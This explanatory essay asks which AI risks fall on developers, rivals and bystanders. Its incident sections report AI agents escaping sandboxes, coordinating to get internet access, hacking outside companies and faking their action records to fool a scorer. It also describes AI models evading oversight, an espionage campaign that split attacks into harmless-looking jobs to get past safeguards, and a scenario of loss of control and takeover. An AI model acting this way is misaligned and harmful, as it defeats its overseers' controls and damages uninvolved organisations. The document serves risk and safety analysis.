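# Which AI risks fall on the developer and which fall on rivals

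## What does it mean for an AI risk to fall on the developer?

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) create dangers for other people and, in some cases, for themselves. Most weapons endanger the target rather than the owner, and a state that has missiles usually feels safer for having them. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm the developer along with everyone else. Whether a developer has a selfish reason to slow down depends a good deal on whether its AI mainly endangers others, as a missile does, or endangers the developer too.

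In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, a May 2023 essay in Time, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, wrote that one side can in principle win an arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drop everyone into the water, including themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar point about states. The first country to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might end up on top of the international order if it kept control of the AI. If it lost control, the AI might end up there instead.

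People who accept all this still disagree about what it means for restraint. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, holds that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, yet he wants a treaty to stop countries from building it. These claims seem slightly at odds. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gave the example of eating sand, which the whole world avoids without any agreement because it is in almost nobody's interest. If dangerous AI were like sand, good information would largely make a treaty unnecessary. Critics of a moratorium, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports their view, think dangerous AI is different because states might all be better off with a mutual halt, but each would still gain by breaking it. That paper argues that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest after all.

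### Who gets hurt

A developer is the company or state that builds an AI system. A rival is a competing company or an adversary state that may build similar AI. A bystander is anyone else who is harmed.

Private harm falls only on the developer whose system causes it. Suppose a company lets AI agents run its servers and they erase its own unreleased models. The company loses years of work, and its competitors lose nothing. Shared harm falls on the developer and everyone else. The usual example is a superintelligence that nobody can stop. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the starkest view, that building one would kill everyone. External harm falls on rivals or bystanders but not on the developer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) gives examples of what a state could do to others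 if it alone had AI that outperformed humans at most mental work, including devastating cyberattacks and influence operations abroad.

Private harm gets less attention than the other two, but *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gives a nearly pure example in a simulated race between companies. In each round, a company chooses either safe development, which moves it one step forward at a cost, or unsafe development, which moves it a step and a half and adds to its own risk of a setback. The leader at the end takes the prize. Only the leader then faces the draw that decides whether the setback happens, so a company that chose unsafe development and lost never suffers one.

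Whether an AI risk falls on the developer depends on whether the developer is taken to be a company or the state it operates in. If a company's system knocks out the power grid in its home country, most of the harm falls outside the company, but much of it falls inside the country.

### Misalignment, loss of control and misuse

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend. This requires neither malice nor, as Rendall and colleagues point out, consciousness. Developers train modern systems, often by rewarding behaviour that looks right, instead of writing goals into them directly, and the training can go wrong in more than one way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries, describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing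 human graders that they were correct, but no better at being correct. The reward was a poor measure of what the developers wanted. In a second experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. The agent learned to go to that place instead of to the coin, so when the researchers moved the coin, it went to the old place and ignored the coin.

Loss of control means that the developer can no longer correct or stop its AI system. Experts differ on how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. Bengio and colleagues use it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.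 *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares such definitions and notes that the loss is not necessarily permanent under the European one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term to even less severe cases, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour.

Who gets hurt depends partly on whether people can shut the system down. A system that runs out of control inside its developer's data centre for an afternoon, until an engineer cuts the power, may harm only the developer, but a powerful system that nobody can ever switch off endangers everyone. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence would stay contained for long, since it could spread copies of itself through the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

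Misuse means using an AI system to do deliberate harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Because the system may be working exactly as its user wishes, Bengio and colleagues list malicious use separately from malfunctions, which include loss of control. But the cause of a harm does not determine who bears it. A state that uses its own AI against an adversary does external harm, at least until the adversary retaliates. A terrorist who uses a company's model to design a contagious virus may infect the company's staff.

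### When holding back pays

Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping development without any promise that rivals will do the same. Whether it pays comes down to a comparison of expected losses. Let H be the total harm if the disaster happens, and s the share of that harm that falls on whoever is deciding. Let Δp ("delta p") be the amount by which the decider's own restraint lowers the probability of the disaster, and G what it gives up by holding back, including the cost of coming second. A purely self-interested decider should hold back when

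s × H × Δp > G

The decider's expected loss is s × H × p₁ if it builds and s × H × p₀ if it holds back, where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the disaster in each case. Holding back therefore reduces the expected loss by s × H × Δp, where Δp is p₁ minus p₀. In practice all four quantities are guesses, and H and G need a common unit, which is awkward when H is measured in lives and G in revenue.

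The share s is usually below one. Bengio and colleagues write that AI developers "currently only internalise some of the potential cost" of the risks, and limited liability is one reason. But even a small share can be a total loss for whoever bears it. If AI killed everyone, the head of an AI company would account for about one eight-billionth of the deaths but would lose their own life, and the United States would account for roughly 4% but would lose its whole population. Evan Hubinger, who works at the leading AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post quoted in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). If that happened, s × H would be as large as it could get for someone in his position, however small s is.

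G is easy to underestimate because it includes the fear of being overtaken. Rendall and colleagues name this as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with setting off a war and losing control of the AI. The fear of losing control belongs on the opposite side of the comparison, which is why two people who both think AI is terribly dangerous can disagree about whether to race. G is also an expected value, so a high enough chance of extinction shrinks it, because winning is worth nothing to a developer who doesn't survive. In Grace's limiting case, a "suicide race", building the AI means certain destruction, so a rival's plans give nobody a reason to join in.

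An example with invented numbers shows how the three kinds of harm differ. A company's system has a 10% chance of disaster, and the company would give up $6 billion by holding back.

Suppose first that the harm is private, and the company bears the entire $100 billion loss. Restraint cuts the probability of that loss from 10% to zero, whatever anyone else does. The left side is 1 × 100 × 0.10, or $10 billion, which exceeds $6 billion, so the company should hold back. A rival can change this decision only by changing G. If a competitor's launch made second place so costly that G rose to $12 billion, the company would go ahead even though the danger to it was the same.

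Now suppose the disaster does $1,000 billion of harm in total and the company bears a tenth of it, so that its own loss is again $100 billion. If the rival holds back, the calculation is the same as before. Suppose instead that the rival builds a system with its own independent 10% chance of causing the same disaster. If both build, the chance that at least one system fails is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If only the rival builds, it is 10%. By holding back, the company therefore lowers the chance of disaster by nine percentage points and its expected loss by $9 billion, which is still more than $6 billion. The remaining 10% risk is alarming, but it is not a reason against holding back, because the company would face it either way.

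In general, if the company's system carries a chance p and the rival's carries an independent chance q, then Δp is p × (1 − q). A rival barely weakens the case for restraint when these chances are small, but greatly weakens it when they are large. If each system carried a 90% chance, the company's restraint would cut the risk from 90% to zero if the rival also held back, but only from 99% to 90% if the rival built its system.

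Assuming that the systems fail independently may also overstate Δp. Perhaps nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and any such system would fail for the same underlying reason. Once the rival builds one, a second builder then adds little or no risk, so Δp is close to zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion differently. In its model, a loss from catastrophe that all players bear equally cancels out of the choice between deploying and delaying.

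The published work closest to the rule is economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). It models companies that choose how fast to develop, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys every company's stake. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, a gap Gan calls the "hazard externality". (Gan's H stands for accumulated hazard over time, not total harm.) In this model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule binding all of them, partly because the others slow only part of the way.

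Last, suppose the harm is purely external, so the same $1,000 billion loss falls entirely on other people. Now s is zero, so the left side is zero however much the company's restraint would reduce the risk. The company goes ahead for its $6 billion, and would do so for any gain, however small, while imposing an expected loss of $100 billion on everyone else. Self-interest gives the developer a reason for restraint only if some of the harm comes back to it, and then the harm is no longer purely external. Between nuclear powers, some of the harm often would come back. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, expects countermeasures to thwart such attempts. But even an unfounded fear might make the rival quicker to launch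 its missiles in a crisis, and some of them would land on the developer's own country.

### Dominant choices, prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

Δp and G can both change with what a rival does, so terms from game theory are useful. A dominant choice is the one that is best for a player whatever the other player does.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant choice, one that is best whatever the other does, but when both follow it they end up worse off than they could have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives an example with caps. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide whether to give their cap to the other. Bill does best to keep his whatever Rose does, because he ends up with two caps instead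 of one if she gives hers away, and one instead of none if she doesn't. The same is true for Rose, so both keep their caps, though both would have preferred to swap.

A stag hunt looks similar, but cooperating can be each player's best choice. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's example, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Neither choice is dominant, because each hunter does best by choosing the same animal as the other. The decision therefore depends on trust. With these numbers, a hunter should go for the stag only if the chance that the partner will turn up is better than three in four.

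A developer considering restraint has to compare it with building in two cases, one where its rival holds back and one where its rival builds. If restraint is better in both cases, it is the dominant choice, and the developer needs no promise from anyone. If building is better in both cases for both developers, building is dominant, and if both would have preferred that neither built, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If restraint is better for each developer only when the other also holds back, they are in a stag hunt, and each one's best choice depends on what it believes the other is doing.

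## Who is harmed when a developer loses control of its AI?

How much of the harm falls on the developer depends mostly on how far the damage spreads. It can stop at the developer's own servers, reach other companies or, if nobody can ever stop the system, reach everyone. There is now evidence for the first two, because in 2026 several AI companies disclosed damage to their own systems or break-ins at other organisations. The case for worrying about harm to everyone still rests on argument.

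### Damage inside the company

In May 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which work through tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. One agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed. It asked for the file in a note that it left on a server the agents used to install software. Other agents found the note and left their own. Within weeks, agents were using the server as a message board to share ways of reaching the internet, which OpenAI had blocked for many of them.

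According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents' traffic knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its cybersecurity tests a few days later. Until then, OpenAI had suffered nearly all of the harm.

The damage was also small, which may have contributed to the problem. A security alert had led staff to the message board on 27 June, and they advised that the test did not need to stop, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report. Harm to a developer gives it a reason to be careful only in proportion to the size of the harm, so a short outage gives it little reason.

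Agents did worse damage on 19 July, when they gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster, a database and storage systems. It reported no effect on its products or its customers' data, but its agents had already broken into another company.

### Break-ins at other organisations

That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents attacked it while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck rebuilt the message board and looked for ways to cheat.

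Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents had soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any flag they had got by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

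The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. According to ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*, Hugging Face warned in an alert that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. The agents also harmed smaller victims by taking over an application that somebody was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and using an account that belonged to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name.

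Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents might be the attackers until 20 July.

OpenAI then locked away the model behind most of the attack and stopped all training on it. It also paused some training of models it meant to release, and the largest such run it had planned was still on hold in late August. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It blames the attack partly on misalignment, including the agents' habit of cheating, their persistence on impossible tasks and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also blames its own failure to run its usual safeguards during the test. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached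 Hugging Face.

METR did not examine the later damage to OpenAI's systems or the company's response. It relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its findings are good evidence about what the agents in the incident did and why, but the account of how the incident harmed OpenAI comes from OpenAI.

Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI's disclosure and found break-ins by its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, and a September follow-up adds a fourth. All four happened during exercises built by the security firm Irregular, in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

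In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic found this incident last and has studied it least, but does not think it was worse than the others.

Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It also deleted records. The model's written reasoning identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

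Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database. That company was a bystander, since Mythos 5 had no information about it when uploading the package.

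The remaining case involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it worked out that the company was real. This was partly luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the attack, it usually carried on.

Anthropic temporarily halted all its cybersecurity tests, eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, and invited METR to investigate. By the end of July, it had reached two of the three organisations in its first report. Neither had noticed the break-in, and a victim that doesn't know about a break-in can't seek compensation from the developer.

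In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models seemed to take the real internet for a simulation. By September it had decided that the models were misaligned. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in only about 1% of cases. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it also found the models reckless in pursuing their tasks. If part of the problem lies in the model, closing the open internet connection would not be enough to protect outsiders. They would also depend on how well the developer has trained the model, which they have no way of checking.

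In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the test rather than the developer. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Meta's incident also happened during testing by Irregular. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that a misconfiguration let one of Meta's models reach the internet, where it exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Meta blamed the misconfiguration and promised to publish a report once it had investigated.

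Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, again while Irregular was testing it. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, said the model had treated the companies' websites as part of the test and had stopped when it identified them as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information from them. Google made sure the companies knew about the break-ins and worked with Irregular to change its testing. Neither the companies nor Google seem to have suffered much harm.

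In all of these incidents, AI models entered systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests, so most of the direct harm fell on outsiders. For Meta and Google, the developer's share of the harm, s, looks close to zero. It was higher for OpenAI, though much of the harm to OpenAI seems to have come from its own decision to stop and make repairs. The public record may overstate how often outsiders are harmed. The companies were testing their models' ability to hack, so a failure was likely to involve hacking someone else's systems. And when a company's AI damages only its own servers, the company has no outside victim to notify, so the public may never hear about it.

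Even a selfish developer could learn from harm to other people. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" because it showed that agents could get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody had asked for. Hugging Face bore the losses, but they were evidence about the chance of a larger disaster that might harm OpenAI itself.

### Damage across the home country

If agents like OpenAI's got into a country's power grid or payment system, and engineers needed weeks to restore it, the company that built the agents could go bankrupt, but the country's losses might be many times what the company was worth. None of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 came near this scale.

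That country would probably be the company's own, because businesses and public agencies there are likely to be among the first to adopt its systems and connect them to important machinery. The damage might also spread to other countries. Anyone in the world could have installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials from its servers in four regions.

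If the damage did stay mostly at home, it would be close to private harm from the state's point of view. A government that kept unreliable agents away from its power grid would protect the grid even if a rival government connected them to its own. A blackout in the rival's country might even give the more careful government some advantage. Fear of this kind of accident therefore gives a state a selfish reason for caution, whatever its rivals do. But it is mainly a reason to be careful about where to connect AI, and a state could do that while still building more powerful systems as fast as it could.

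### Permanent loss of control everywhere

Being careful about what a superintelligence is connected to might not be enough. The argument that a misaligned one would endanger everyone, including its builder, starts from the fact that developers can't reliably give AI systems the aims they intend. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's, and OpenAI found that its training had reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face.

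A superintelligence can probably achieve more of its aims, whatever they are, if it stays switched on and gains more money, computing power and access. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it doesn't require any hostility towards people. Small versions of it appeared in 2026, when Mythos 5 searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number and some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials that might help the group.

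An AI system that understood that people might switch it off or retrain it would have a reason to hide its plans until they could no longer interfere. OpenAI's agents researched how to alter the records of their own actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found successful fakery in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of it small-scale. A superintelligence would by definition be far more capable than the people watching it. If it had also copied itself to other computers, as Rendall and colleagues fear, its developer could not stop it by cutting the power.

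This argument applies to the developer too. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into OpenAI as well as Hugging Face. If a system's aims leave out human welfare, they also leave out the welfare of the developer's staff. The developer may even be the system's first obstacle, since its engineers can switch the system off and the system runs on computers in the developer's data centres.

Today's systems may not have aims beyond their current task. Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing anything except the exercises it had set. When it reran the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder about which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board, described the attack as unethical and refused to join. If future systems stay like this, loss of control might only ever be a series of accidents, each ending when the task does. But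 Mythos 5 stopped only 40% of the time if it had taken three more steps since the reminder. Developers also want persistence, and OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent.

Taking over the world may also require much more than intelligence. A superintelligence would need factories, electricity and probably many cooperative people, and its opponents would have powerful AI of their own. The systems of 2026 often failed at much easier things. Mythos 5 never paid for its phone number, and OpenAI's agents repeatedly interfered with each other's work. However, these failures may be weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters, and OpenAI took about another week to realise that the agents were its own.

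Small failures may teach developers how to prevent large ones. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is progress, though 30% is still high. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. One investigator of the Hugging Face attack is less optimistic about learning in time. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, the investigator calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

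Even if all these doubts deserve weight, they don't make the danger negligible. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to each of four claims: that the first superintelligence will be misaligned, that it will seek power, that it will succeed, and that it will not spare its builder. If each figure assumes the earlier claims are true, the chance of all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%. These numbers are invented, but a person with serious doubts about every step can still end up with a frightening probability.

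The claim about the developer matters most for deciding who bears the harm. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Its goals might require very little, or leaving people alone might be easier than killing them. Humanity would then lose control of its future while most people went on living. The total harm, H, would be smaller, but everyone would still share it. The developer would be better off than other people only if the system still favored it in a distorted way, perhaps by protecting the company's staff or home country while disregarding everyone else. Nobody can rule this out, but a developer that relies on it is hoping that alignment will fail in a way that happens to suit the developer.

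### Why staying out gives no protection

Having no part in OpenAI's test did not protect Hugging Face. If a superintelligence escaped everyone's control, every company and country would be similarly exposed, including those that had refused to build one.

Suppose six developers each build a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a shared disaster. The chance that at least one system causes a disaster is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If one developer drops out, the risk to everyone, including that developer, falls only to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Dropping out would eliminate the developer's risk if each system could harm only the company that built it, but because the disaster is shared, the developer is still exposed to five systems it does not control.

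A developer that would share in the harm from a rival's disaster has a selfish interest in how careful that rival is. In the earlier example, a company stood to lose $100 billion in a shared disaster, and the combined risk was 19% if it and its rival both built. If better safety work halved the rival's risk from 10% to 5%, the combined risk would fall to 14.5%, and the company's expected loss would fall by $4.5 billion. The company could sensibly pay up to that much to make its rival's AI safer, leaving aside any help this gave the rival in the market. If a disaster harmed only the developer that caused it, the company would not have this reason to pay anything.

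## Who is harmed when AI is used to attack?

During the break-ins of 2026, AI systems harmed outsiders without anyone telling them to. Deliberate attackers choose their victims, so who gets hurt depends mostly on who is using the AI. "Misuse" covers a state using its own AI against an adversary, an adversary using or stealing a developer's AI, and criminals or terrorists using whatever they can get. Only a state that attacks with its own AI can expect the harm to fall mainly on its rivals. Foreign spies and criminals may turn a company's AI on the company's customers or country.

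### States using their own AI

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports from several news organisations that the US military used Anthropic's Claude during its strikes on Iran in early 2026. Claude reportedly helped with intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The strikes hurt Iran, however much Claude contributed. If attacks with AI had no further consequences, the harm would be purely external.

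Iran's retaliation included attacks in early March that damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The US military runs some of its work with Claude on AWS. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had deliberately targeted the data centre in Bahrain to learn how such centres support enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon said two sites in the United Arab Emirates took direct hits, while a drone that landed nearby damaged the one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. A week later, it was still unclear whether they had affected any US military computing.

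These losses are hard to blame on AI, since Iran was already at war and had other reasons to attack American companies in the Gulf. But a military that runs AI on commercial servers makes those servers worth attacking, and the harm then falls partly on Amazon and on people trying to pay for groceries. Data centres are also easy targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that an attacker can take one offline by disabling some of its cooling equipment.

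### Adversaries using the developer's AI

A company that sells its AI to the public can't easily keep foreign spies from using it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025.

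The group's operators picked the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless separately. Claude mapped the targets' networks, wrote code to exploit the flaws it found, tried out stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People approved the attack itself and decided what to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. Claude also made things up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

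Nearly all of the direct harm fell on the organisations that the group broke into. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banned the accounts and improved its detection, which is a small loss for a company of its size. Anthropic could have prevented only some of the harm by holding Claude back, and perhaps only a little. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, and without Claude it could have hired more people or tried another company's model.

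Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers newer cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a hacking operation with links to Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as people connected to US foreign policy. It stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The group used AI agents to test whether security products could detect its malware, and the agents rewrote any malware that was detected until it got through. Other cases involved weapons software and users tied to Iran and Yemen, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

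A company and its home state have different stakes in this kind of misuse. Anthropic can lose some reputation and customers, while the United States can lose military secrets or see an ally lose a war, and has no product sales to offset such losses. A government might therefore want stricter limits on who can use a model than the company would choose.

### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals who use AI mostly harm bystanders. Anthropic's 2026 report describes several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. Others took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also stole keys for AI services from one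 victim and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

These attacks no longer require much expertise. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that technical skill no longer separated the dangerous users from the rest. How well users organised AI tools to work together mattered more.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why it is so hard to keep such abilities from criminals and terrorists. The most advanced AI keeps getting more expensive to build, but any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. Something that requires a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. Governments could track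 large stocks at first, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a big enough garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would rather prepare during the delay between the first powerful system and the cheap copies, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". Power companies could fix their software, and health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and build better systems for spotting outbreaks. She admits that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very quickly. She also leaves loss of control out of her argument, because people have long adapted to dangerous tools in bad hands but have never lived with machines more capable than they are.

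If Toner is right, one developer's restraint mainly delays misuse. Suppose a company could build a system with a dangerous hacking ability today, its nearest competitor could do so in six months, and cheap copies appear two years after the first system. Criminals then get the ability in two years if the company goes ahead and in two and a half if it holds back. The extra six months might help defenders, but most of the benefit would go to strangers, and the company would lose sales.

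Biological weapons are more likely to harm the developer too, since a contagious virus could infect its staff. Toner thinks that AI is already close to helping novices make known pathogens, and that work on defences should therefore start now.

### Weapons that hit their own side

A state that attacks only its adversaries can still be harmed by its own weapons. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, is much older than modern AI, but it can identify and fire at a target with very little human input. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide what to do. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed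 its pilot.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's record and reported in 2005 that the system had run largely automatically. The army had trained its operators to trust the software. Better training and more human control could reduce the danger, and the army had a strong reason to want both because Patriot had killed airmen on its own side.

The United States had much less reason to switch Patriot off, because Iraq was firing real missiles at Kuwait. In the rule for when holding back is worthwhile, s was close to one, but H was three deaths, and G included everyone a missile might kill if Patriot didn't stop it. The United States kept using Patriot. Militaries that let AI identify targets will probably respond to accidents in much the same way, by fixing the system and continuing to use it. But the accidents could be larger, because if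 the same software ran hundreds of weapons, one mistake could recur in many places before anyone had time to think.

### Leaks and copies

EternalBlue was code that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to break into foreign computers. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it online, and within three months other countries' hackers had used it in two of the most damaging cyberattacks in history.

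In May 2017, the WannaCry attack spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking victims' files and demanding a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which cancelled more than 19,000 appointments, according to an estimate by the UK's National Audit Office. Estimates of total damage ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

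In June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya in Ukraine through a popular accounting program. It destroyed data wherever it spread, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million and the American delivery company FedEx about $400 million, together roughly an eighth of the total. The leak of EternalBlue, which the United States had built to spy on foreigners, therefore contributed to large American losses, though NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords. NotPetya harmed the attackers' own side too, since it also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

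Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in March, two months before WannaCry. Organisations therefore had the adaptation buffer Toner describes, but many did not use it to install the fix.

An AI model is also a set of files, which a thief can copy while the owner keeps the original. A rival doesn't need the files, because it can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing this secretly through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies and the figures are its own, but it describes their methods in detail. It has seen no such attempts on Claude Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations.

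Copying a model through distillation first hurts the company that built it, which loses some of its lead. It can also hurt the company's home country, because the copy doesn't inherit the safeguards that stop the original from helping attackers. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects.

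Copying also makes being first less valuable. If a year's lead would be worth $10 billion to a company but rivals can copy its model in six months, its lead is worth perhaps $5 billion. This lowers G and makes holding back more attractive, though the company may improve its security instead of slowing down. Between states, better security could create a different problem.

### The Manhattan Trap

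*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a state racing to build superintelligence faces a dilemma. If rivals can steal its research, it will lose its lead. If security is too good for that, they may attack the project instead. A secure project would probably occupy only a few sites, which would make it easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman respond to people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. Those people usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. A rival would then see the American project as a threat to its survival, especially if superintelligence could disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. The rival might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous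 than waiting.

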